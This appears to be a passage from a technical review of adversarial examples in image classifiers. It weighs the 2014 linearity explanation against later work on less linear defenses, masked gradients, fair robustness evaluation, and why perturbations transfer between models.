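The reply fits the training results. The table shows what a gradient attack does when the response is steep or shallow compared with the score gap.

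| Response within the budget | One gradient step | Many gradient steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep and straight | Succeeds | Succeed | Softmax regression on MNIST |
| Steep and strongly curved | Often fails | Succeed | A network after catastrophic overfitting |
| Shallow and straight | Fails | Fail | An ideal robust network |

Ordinary networks fall between the first two rows, since one step often fools them but more steps work better.

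The reply keeps the arithmetic of the 2014 paper but changes its claim about the cause. If steepness is the problem, making a network less linear near its training images doesn't help, contrary to the paper's prediction. FGSM training shows that reducing linearity this way can hide the problem.

Shallow linear models are "too linear" in the narrower sense that they can't bend enough to be flat near the data and steep elsewhere. Deep networks don't have this limitation, since FGSM training can bend their loss within eight gray levels and PGD training can make it much less steep around the images. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that standard training doesn't require the learned function to resist adversarial examples. It rewards the right answer at each training image and places no direct limit on how quickly the network's output may change nearby.

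## Whether less linear models resist attack

Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that less linear models would resist attack, and saw a "fundamental tension" between this resistance and ease of training. They hoped better optimization methods would eventually make more nonlinear models trainable. Several groups have since built such models and reported high accuracy under attack. When other researchers attacked some of these models with methods tailored to their design, most or all of the reported robustness disappeared.

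### Models that respond only near stored patterns

The 2014 evidence came from radial basis function (RBF) networks. In its simplest form, a unit with a stored point μ has the output

exp(−β‖x − μ‖²)

where β sets how quickly the response fades with distance. With a single input, μ = 1 and β = 1, the output is 1 at x = 1, 0.37 at x = 2 and 0.0001 at x = 4. A linear unit's response would keep growing in one direction.

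On MNIST, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of FGSM images with ε = 0.25, compared with 99.9% for softmax regression. Its average confidence was only 1.2% on these wrong answers and 60.6% on clean digits. Its confidence in all ten classes can be near zero at once because each class has its own output. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune" because of this low confidence.

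The network still gave the wrong answer on more than half the images, so this immunity is useful only if the system can decline to answer when its confidence is low. Such a system may be protected, because an attacker would have to bring the image close to another class's stored point to get a confident wrong answer. If the unit responds only within a small enough region, a person would also see the other class in that image. But FGSM doesn't aim for confident errors, so this test doesn't show whether an attacker could produce them. The paper also gives no error rate on clean digits, so it is unclear how many of the errors the attack caused.

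The same selectivity makes RBF units poor classifiers. A 7 shifted by a few pixels differs from the stored 7 at many positions, so the unit barely responds to it. Goodfellow and colleagues described this as a trade-off between precision, the share of a unit's responses that are correct, and recall, the share of a class's members that it responds to. An RBF unit has high precision but low recall, whereas a linear unit has high recall because it responds to everything far enough in one direction, including inputs that don't look like digits.

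"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tried models between these extremes, such as deep RBF networks, but those quadratic enough to resist attack fit even their training data poorly. The prediction that less linear models resist attack therefore remains untested for accurate deep networks. Resistance means little in a model that hasn't learned the task, since no attack can change the output of a classifier that gives every image the same label.

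*Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) describes deep RBF networks that can reject an input instead of classifying it. An optimizer-based attack still found adversarial examples for them, but the changes were easy to see, while the same attack's changes for a convolutional network were imperceptible. The deep RBF network was also much less confident about the altered images than about the originals. These results are encouraging, but a better attack might find smaller changes, because the change that one attack needs is only an upper limit on the distance to the decision boundary.

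Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, studied another model that compares inputs with stored patterns, and this one stayed accurate. It learns 2,000 patterns and measures each one's overlap with the image by taking their dot product. In simplified terms, it raises the positive overlaps to a power n and adds them up as votes for the classes. At n = 2, ten patterns with an overlap of 0.6 outweigh a single pattern with an overlap of 0.9, by 3.6 to 0.81. At n = 30, the single pattern outweighs the ten by a factor of about 19,000. Raising n therefore shifts the model from combining many features to matching the image to its closest prototype.

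Test error on MNIST stayed between 1.4% and 1.8% for powers n from 2 to 30. To find adversarial examples, Krotov and Hopfield moved each digit along a gradient until the model's top two classes had equal scores. With low powers, which make the model equivalent to a ReLU network, the result looked like the original digit with some speckled noise. With n = 30, it looked like a blend of two digits. The n = 30 model correctly classified 97% of the adversarial images made for the n = 2 and n = 3 models.

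Neither test shows how robust the model is. The images made for the low-power models lay just past those models' boundaries, so a model with a different boundary might classify them correctly without being robust. The blended digits show where one gradient path crosses the boundary, but there could be a closer crossing in another direction. Krotov and Hopfield reported no perturbation sizes and tried no attack that works without gradients.

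They presented their explanation as similar to the 2014 one, but qualified it by noting that replacing the ReLUs in ordinary networks with higher powers made those networks more resistant to attack, though still less resistant than the dense memories. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) likewise warns against assuming that every network with high-degree activations is robust. Any protection may therefore come from prototype matching more than from nonlinearity in general. *Dense Hopfield Networks in the Teacher-Student Setting* (2024) explains theoretically why matching prototypes is more robust than combining features.

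### Saturated networks

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, tried to stop small effects from adding up in the way the 2014 paper describes. In a biological neuron, switch-like mechanisms in the branches that receive signals allow only tens to hundreds of inputs to add up linearly. To imitate this, the researchers added a training penalty that pushes each unit toward the flat part of its response, where a sigmoid's output is close to 0 or 1 and a ReLU's is zero. If most units operate in the flat part of their response, small changes to the input should have little effect on the output.

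On MNIST with ε = 0.25, Nayebi and Ganguli's saturated networks kept 94% to 98% accuracy under FGSM, although they had never trained on adversarial examples. Ordinary networks kept at most 6%, and adversarially trained networks kept 82% to 91%. Nayebi and Ganguli also reported that the saturated networks strongly resisted multi-step attacks.

Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017) offered a simpler explanation in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient produces a full-sized perturbation. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and a small enough gradient rounds to zero. For example, when a sigmoid unit's input is 20, its output is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1, which makes the computed slope zero. When the input is 10, the output is about 0.99995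 and the slope is about 0.00005, which the computer can represent.

In Brendel and Bethge's version of the saturated sigmoid network, every entry of the gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the images. FGSM left those images unchanged, so the network's accuracy under attack was mostly its accuracy on clean digits. They then computed the gradient with less steep sigmoids, which hardly changed the units' outputs. When they applied the resulting perturbation to the unmodified network, its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. A similar correction at the output of the ReLU network reduced its accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%. They had rebuilt both networks without the original code, so they couldn't be certain that the same attack would defeat Nayebi and Ganguli's original networks.

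Nayebi and Ganguli also found that their networks had a few very large weights and many near zero, and they showed that weights distributed this way can protect even a linear classifier. For a given Euclidean length, concentrating the weights lowers the sum of their absolute values, which limits how much a max-norm attack can change the output. This protection comes from a less steep response and requires no saturation or other nonlinearity.

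### Thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all

Buckman and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding in 2018 in an explicit attempt to break the linearity that the 2014 paper had identified as the cause of adversarial examples. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a change that crosses no threshold has no effect. The network can give each brightness level its own weight, so it no longer has to respond in proportion to brightness.

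But a pixel close to a threshold needs only a tiny change to flip a whole digit of its code. If brightness values are spread evenly over ten levels, a change of up to eight gray levels can push about 60% of pixels across a threshold. An attacker can still add up many small effects by choosing which thresholds to cross.

Thermometer encoding changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, kept the jumps when computing the network's answer but replaced them with a gradual ramp when computing the gradient. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values changed by at most about eight gray levels, this attack reduced the accuracy of a thermometer-encoded network from the reported 50% to 0%. For a network that combined the encoding with adversarial training, it reduced accuracy from the reported 80% to 30%. Adversarial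 training without the encoding gave about 50%, so adding the encoding had weakened the defense.

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) introduced discontinuities into the network. A k-winners-take-all layer keeps its k largest values and sets the others to zero. A small change to the input can alter which values it keeps, making the output jump. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that changing the input by less than 0.1% was enough to cause such jumps. Between jumps the loss was nearly constant, so the gradient at any single point was a poor predictor of the loss farther away.

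They attacked the network using gradients averaged over 20,000 random points around the current image. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to eight gray levels, this cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 from a reported 13.1% to 0%, and that of an adversarially trained one from 50.0% to 0.16%.

The table gives accuracy under attack, as first reported and after re-testing. The re-test figures for the saturated networks come from Brendel and Bethge's rebuilt versions.

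| Model | Images | As first reported | After re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated sigmoid network | MNIST | 94.4% | 1.7% |
| Saturated ReLU network | MNIST | 94.6% | 8.4% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| k-winners-take-all | CIFAR-10 | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% |

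All three re-tests replaced the model's gradient with that of a smoother function. The perturbations they found also fooled the original models, so the nonlinearity had hidden the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Flat stretches and jumps made the models' outputs irregular over very small distances, but the outputs still changed enough over the full perturbation budget for an attack to succeed.

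Hidden gradients also made adversarial training less effective for two of these designs, because the attack used in training missed adversarial examples that a stronger attack could find, as happens in FGSM training.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that k-winners-take-all, a defense that makes a network less linear, could even create new adversarial examples, because the network's scores fluctuate so much that an image it would otherwise classify confidently might end up close to an error.

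### A filter modeled on the retina

A more recent design inspired by biology has the same problem. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, a fixed filter processes each image before an ordinary network classifies it. The filter simulates one light-sensitive cell per pixel, with electrical connections between neighboring cells, for 300 milliseconds. It then passes each cell's peak voltage to the network. On grayscale CIFAR-10 images, three networks with the filter kept 44% to 68% accuracy under PGD. With random black and white pixels added to the training images, they kept 69% to 85%.

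Those attacks didn't use gradients through the filter. The researchers later rewrote it as a 600-layer network so that gradients could pass through it, and FGSM and PGD then succeeded. They concluded that the connections between cells probably mask the true gradient.

In the earlier results, two of the three networks trained with added noise were more accurate under PGD than under FGSM, at 83% against 76% and 85% against 79%. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among the signs of a masked gradient, since a many-step attack should do at least as well as a single-step one.

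The researchers defend the design by pointing out that the brain sends no feedback signals to the retina. That may be a good reason not to train the filter, but an attacker who knows the filter's equations can still compute its gradient.

### Smoother activations and adversarial training

If hidden gradients weaken adversarial training, more informative ones might strengthen it. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, tested this by replacing the ReLU with activation functions whose slope changes gradually. One of these was Parametric Softplus,

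f(x) = (1/α) × log(1 + exp(αx))

with α = 10, which follows the ReLU closely but rounds off its corner. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with single-step attacks from random starting points and tested them with 200-step PGD, using a budget of four gray levels. Accuracy under attack was 33.0% with the ReLU, 38.7% with Parametric Softplus and 42.3% with SiLU, which multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly with SiLU, from 68.8% to 69.7%.

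To find out why, they kept the ReLU for computing the network's outputs and used the smooth function only for computing gradients during training. Accuracy under attack was 34.5% when only the training attack used the smoother gradients, 35.8% when only the weight updates did, and 36.9% when both did. The finished network still used ordinary ReLUs, so smoother gradients alone accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement from Parametric Softplus.

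Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) found a more limited benefit when the training attack was stronger, in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They trained ResNet-18 networks against ten-step PGD and compared activation functions by their maximum curvature. The table gives accuracy under attack with a budget of eight gray levels. The last column is for the version of each network saved during training that did best on separate validation images.

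| Images | Activation | Training images | Test images, end of training | Test images, best saved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SiLU | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ReLU | 79.9% | 18.8% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SiLU | 37.8% | 24.3% | 25.8% |

SiLU greatly reduced overfitting, and on CIFAR-100 it prevented most of the loss of robustness late in training. But ReLU did about as well or slightly better when training stopped at the best point. The large gain on ImageNet may therefore depend partly on training with a weak attack.

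Singla and colleagues also found that an activation function didn't have to be smooth to reduce overfitting to adversarial examples. Leaky ReLU, which has a corner but gives negative inputs a slope above zero, also reduced it when its two slopes were similar enough. Smooth functions with high curvature could do worse than the ReLU. In these experiments, units that were closer to linear overfitted less, which is hard to reconcile with the 2014 prediction.

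A bound that they cite gives one reason why curvature can hurt. Suppose a quadratic approximation describes the score gap near an image accurately. If c is the size of the gap, g its gradient and ν the largest curvature toward the wrong class, then the Euclidean distance to the boundary is at least

(‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, this guaranteed distance is close to 1 when the curvature ν is near zero, as for a linear model, and 0.5 when ν = 4. For a given slope and gap, curvature in the attacker's favor brings the boundary closer. Opposite curvature would push the boundary away, but an attacker can choose among many directions and needs only one that helps.

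### Comparing architectures under equal training

Comparing widely used architectures is another way to test whether a network's form affects its robustness. Early studies reported that vision transformers resisted attack better than convolutional networks. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) attributes many of these results to unfair comparisons between large transformers with extensive pre-training and smaller convolutional networks.

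In 2021, Bai and colleagues compared DeiT-S, a small transformer, with ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar capacity. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that they found the two equally robust to adversarial attacks once both used the same training recipe. The transformer still did better on images unlike its training data, so robustness to unfamiliar images doesn't guarantee resistance to attacks.

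Later comparisons don't all agree. *EasyRobust* (2025), a benchmark of adversarially trained ImageNet models, found transformers ahead of convolutional networks under AutoAttack with a budget of four gray levels. But its training recipe also made a small transformer 3.7 percentage points more accurate under attack than a model of the same size in an earlier study. Because training alone can change accuracy this much, small differences between architectures are hard to interpret. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also cites a special form of regularization that made transformers more robust than convolutional networks.

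In any case, these comparisons provide little evidence about linearity. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer were about equally linear along random directions, so a difference in robustness between two such networks would probably have another cause.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) differ more clearly from ordinary ones. They learn a separate curve for every connection, whereas ordinary networks multiply each input by a weight and apply a fixed activation. *CVKAN* (2025) cites a finding that large KANs resist attack better than multilayer perceptrons, the standard fully connected networks. *Exploring Adversarial Transferability between Kolmogorov-arnold Networks* (2025) described the robustness of different KAN designs as largely unexplored. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) has since begun to compare KAN designs systematically on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a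 set of photographed house numbers, using adversarial training and two methods that can certify robustness. A learned curve can be steep or shallow, so the flexibility of KANs doesn't by itself imply more or less robustness.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of the 2014 prediction would compare models with similar accuracy on clean images, similar capacity and the same training. Otherwise a model may seem robust because it has learned less, as the shallow RBF network may have, or because it was trained better.

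The attack also has to fit the model. An attacker who knows that a layer has jumps or flat stretches can compute the gradient from a smooth substitute, as in the re-tests. If the model uses adversarial training, the attack used in training needs the same adjustment. Athalye and colleagues add that a test shouldn't limit the attacker to a few steps, because making an attack slower doesn't make a model more robust.

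At least one attack in an evaluation should use no gradients, relying only on the model's scores or final answers for many altered images. Tramèr and colleagues note that even attacks that use only the final answers can do as well as gradient attacks if they run long enough. Adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy of the model are not an adequate substitute, since even the best of these attacks typically succeed less than half the time. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that the k-winners-take-all paper's only test without the model's own gradients was a weak attack from a separately trained copy.

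Athalye and colleagues list several results that suggest a gradient attack has failed to find adversarial examples that exist:

- One step works better than many.
- An attack without gradients works better than one with them.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Increasing the budget doesn't increase the success rate.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

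Passing these checks would make a claim of robustness more credible but wouldn't show that nonlinearity caused the robustness. If a less linear model is also less steep, as Nayebi and Ganguli intended theirs to be, its robustness could come from either property.

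## Why one perturbation fools many images and models

Goodfellow and colleagues called transfer the "most intriguing fact" about adversarial examples. They hypothesized that neural networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Such a classifier learns nearly the same weights from different samples of the data, so a perturbation aligned with those weights should fool all of these networks. If they are right, one perturbation should also work on many images, and different models should give the same wrong answers.

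### The 2014 agreement test

To test the second prediction, they made adversarial MNIST digits with a maxout network and gave them to two other models, softmax regression, which is linear, and a shallow RBF network, which is not. When softmax regression also misclassified a digit, it gave the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, the rate was 54.3%. Over all the digits that fooled the maxout network, the two models gave the same wrong class 54.6% and 16.0% of the time, respectively. Together, these rates imply that softmax regression misclassified about 65% of these digits and the RBF network about 29%.

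The linear model's higher agreement fits the hypothesis. Both rates are far above the 11% expected from random choice among nine wrong digits, but that baseline is too low because models don't spread their errors evenly. When the maxout network classified pure noise as a digit, it chose "5" 45.3% of the time and never "8". Almost any classifier that has learned the digits is also more likely to label an altered 4 as a 9 than as a 0. The RBF network agreed with softmax regression 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as a sign that it is partly linear, but similarities between digits could produce the same agreement.

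MNIST is also an easy case for the hypothesis, because a linear classifier does nearly as well on it as a deep network. When Tramèr and colleagues trained models to tell 3s from 7s, the linear model reached 98.2% accuracy and the deep one 99.3%. The gap is much wider on photographs. A linear classifier that Fawzi and colleagues trained on airplanes and automobiles misclassified 14.5% of its own training images. A network that classifies photographs well therefore can't resemble a linear classifier as closely.

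### One pattern for most photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) provided the strongest support for the first prediction in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They built a single pattern from 10,000 training images. Whenever the pattern failed to fool the network on an image, they added the smallest change that would take that image across the decision boundary, then brought the pattern back within a fixed size limit. When no pixel value could change by more than 10 gray levels, the finished pattern changed the predicted label of 77.8% to 93.7% of new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. The patterns also changed 39% to 74% of the labels on networks they were not made for.

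To explain this, the group found the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many images. Each perturbation is perpendicular to the nearest part of the decision boundary, so it shows which way the boundary faces there. These directions had much in common. A random perturbation confined to the 100 directions that best summarized them fooled the network CaffeNet on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for an unrestricted random perturbation of the same Euclidean length. The universal perturbation fooled it on about 85%.

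Unlike FGSM's success, the universal pattern's success directly supports the 2014 claim that a perturbation's direction matters more than the input's position. But position still matters a great deal, because a shared direction needs a much larger perturbation. The group estimates that the smallest perturbation tailored to a typical image has a Euclidean norm of about 50 gray levels, while the universal pattern had a norm of 2,000, about 40 times as large.

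A linear classifier with many classes would behave similarly. If a perturbation raises one class's score relative to all the others, it does so by the same amount on every image, so a large enough perturbation would make the classifier assign every image to that class. In line with this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that universal patterns pushed most images toward a few "dominant" labels. The shared directions are also consistent with a linear classifier, because its boundaries between 1,000 classes can face in at most 999 independent directions, out of 150,528 for a color photograph.

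However, five universal patterns for the same network were nearly perpendicular to one another, so no single direction accounts for the weakness. Training the network further on images with such patterns added to them lowered the success rate of a newly computed pattern from 93.7% to 76.2%, and repeating the procedure brought no further improvement.

### How much of the adversarial space two models share

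Tramèr and colleagues measured how many of the adversarial directions that fool one model also fool another. Of the 44 perpendicular directions per image that fooled their fully connected MNIST network, about 25 also fooled a second, deeper one. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the second network 89% of the time. Between two convolutional networks, only about 2 of 15 directions transferred, although 63% of the random mixtures still fooled the second network.

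A second experiment explains why so many perturbations transfer. The researchers moved digits in a straight line until they reached each model's decision boundary, where the model changed its answer. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the original digit, whether the line followed an adversarial direction, a random one, or the direction of the nearest digit from another class. Between two ordinary deep networks, the average gap in the adversarial direction was 0.32, while the boundary was 1.64 from the digit. A perturbation that goes about 20% past the first network's boundary will therefore typically cross the second's.

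Some perturbations transfer between models even though no model is used to compute them. Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s and 7s toward the other class by a Euclidean distance of 4, parallel to the line between the two class means. Accuracy fell to 39% for a linear model, 51% for a quadratic one, 43% for a fully connected network and 76% for a convolutional one. They proved that such a shift can fool a nonlinear model if the model's internal features preserve the shift's direction well enough. This explanation is close to the 2014 hypothesis, but the direction comes from the data rather than from any network's weights.

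Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model. They altered two central pixels of each digit so that the pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. The product of the two pixels then identifies the class perfectly, and a quadratic model can compute this product but a linear model can't. Small perturbations still fooled both models, with the usual gradient attack working on the linear one and a change of sign in the central pixels working on the quadratic one. Neither perturbation fooled the other model, although more than 60% of adversarial examples had transferred on unaltered digits. Two vulnerable models therefore share adversarial examples only if they also rely on the same evidence.

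### Nearly perpendicular gradients on ImageNet

The hypothesis fit large networks less well. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested attacks on five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. When an attack on one network aimed for any wrong answer, the other networks classified only 5% to 39% of the altered images correctly. When it aimed for a particular wrong label, another network gave that label for at most 4% of the images. Attacking four networks at once raised that share to between 11% and 46% on the fifth.

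These perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 gray levels, or 30 for the attacks on four networks. Perturbations below 2 gray levels fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly to others.

The low rate for chosen labels doesn't directly contradict the 2014 agreement test, where the attack could produce any wrong class. But it shows that networks agree much more on which directions lead out of the correct class than on how the other 999 classes are arranged. In plots around one photograph, all five networks had similar boundaries for the correct class but gave different labels farther out.

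Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular, and concluded that the 2014 explanation, in which perturbations align with weights the models share, does not hold on ImageNet. Under a linear approximation, a Euclidean step of length ε along one network's gradient raises another network's loss by

ε × (size of the second network's gradient) × (cosine of the angle between the gradients)

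A large enough perturbation can fool a second network even if its cosine with that network's gradient is tiny. If the second network's boundary is 0.1 gray levels away along its own gradient, a perturbation of 23 gray levels reaches it with a cosine of only 0.0043. Two random directions in a color photograph typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, so a perturbation can be almost perpendicular to the gradient and still align with it enough to reach the boundary. This arithmetic is only a rough guide, because the linear approximation of a trained network fails long before 23 gray levels.

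*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) also attributes transfer to the size of the target model's gradient and its alignment with the attacker's gradient, and adds a third factor, how much the loss of the attacker's model varies with its training data. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) confirmed in local simulations that adversarial examples transfer better when the target's gradient is larger. However, *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) reports that the alignment between two models' gradients may worsen as a multi-step attack continues.

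Other details in the plots of Liu and colleagues are clearly nonlinear. Moving the photograph against the attack direction should make a linear two-class model more certain of the correct answer. In the plots, this led to a wrong answer sooner than moving in a random direction did. One network, VGG-16, also had a small hole of wrong answers inside the region of the correct class. The other four networks had no such hole, so a perturbation that ended in it would not transfer to them. Such holes can exist, but they can't explain why so many adversarial examples transfer.

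### Useful but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers the main rival explanation. In the paper, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse that correlation. Training rewards any useful feature, including patterns that people can't see. Two networks trained on similar data will learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those correlations will fool both.

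Their main experiment is the relabeling test that Shamir and colleagues later reinterpreted geometrically. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on the relabeled adversarial images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the wrong labels were chosen at random. In a harder version, all images from a class received the same wrong label, so their visible content was consistently paired with that label. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing.

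To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabeled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures is a small sample, and a general similarity to ResNet-50 could explain both results. They also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that don't transfer and found that networks couldn't learn a good classifier from them. This supports their account of transfer, but they acknowledge it also means that fragile features don't explain every adversarial example.

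### Transfer between modern image models

Recent measurements suggest that robust features matter for transfer too. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of convolutional networks and vision transformers on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack was designed to transfer and could change each pixel value by at most 16 gray levels. The table gives the average accuracy of the attacked networks, so a lower figure means stronger transfer.

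| Network used to make the attack | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Attacks computed on adversarially trained networks transferred better than those computed on ordinary networks, especially to other adversarially trained networks. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks rely on visible parts of objects, such as an ostrich's head and legs, which other networks also use. Ordinary networks, in their view, rely more on fine texture. However, the adversarial training used a budget of only 2 gray levels, an eighth of the attack's budget. The adversarially trained networks also misclassified 28% to 50% of clean images, which accounts for some of their low accuracy under attack.

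*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found a similar pattern with plain PGD. Robust classifiers were sensitive in similar parts of the image, and attacks transferred well between them. When a pair included an ordinary classifier, the sensitive parts had almost no similarity and attacks transferred weakly. Awad and colleagues, by contrast, report strong transfer to ordinary networks, perhaps because their attack was designed to transfer.

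If transfer came only from fragile features, adversarial training should make a network's adversarial examples less effective at fooling other networks, because it discourages the use of those features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) addresses this problem by arguing that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones.

Universal patterns still work on modern models. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) made such patterns for CLIP models with a budget of 12 gray levels and tested them on nine CLIP encoders that they had not used to make them. A pattern made with one encoder removed 31.2% of the targets' ImageNet accuracy, and one made with a pool of 64 encoders removed 63.4%. Patterns made on convolutional encoders did poorly against transformers, but those made on transformers did better against convolutional encoders. Encoders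 trained on satellite and aerial images produced patterns that resembled such images.

Adversarial examples can transfer between models that don't share an architecture or a full training set. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), the researchers excluded every source model that had the same backbone network as the target or had trained on all of the target's manipulated images. Attacks using the remaining sources together still had an average success rate of 64.5%. Attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer have also improved since 2016. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that images made with several public CLIP models can steer closed commercial systems.

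### Where the two explanations differ

Both explanations predict that adversarial examples will transfer between models trained on different samples of the same data, and that random noise will transfer much less. Both also fit the nearby boundaries, the success of shifting digits between class means, and universal perturbations. The two explanations are nearly the same for a linear classifier, because its weights record which pixels correlate with the label. Two such classifiers have similar weights because they have learned the same features.

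The 2014 hypothesis and the feature explanation differ when networks learn features that no linear classifier could use. The feature explanation allows transfer between networks even if neither resembles a linear model, which fits the ImageNet results better. It also explains why relabeled adversarial images can teach a network to classify real ones, and why universal patterns reflect the training data. The 2014 hypothesis predicts neither of these results when the features are ones a linear classifier couldn't use. Both explanations fit the failure of transfer on the altered digits, because the quadratic model had learned a feature that the linear one could not. The superposition account adds that models must also arrange their features similarly. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements converged.

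The feature explanation describes which patterns networks share, but not why such a small change is enough to reverse them. One answer, from the linear explanation, is that many weak effects add up.

Repeating the 2014 agreement test on ImageNet would help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would make adversarial examples with one network, then measure how often a second network and a linear classifier trained on the same photographs gave the same wrong answers as the first network. If the linear classifier did so about as often as the second network, that would support the 2014 hypothesis. If the second network did so much more often, the two networks would have to share something that the linear classifier had not learned.
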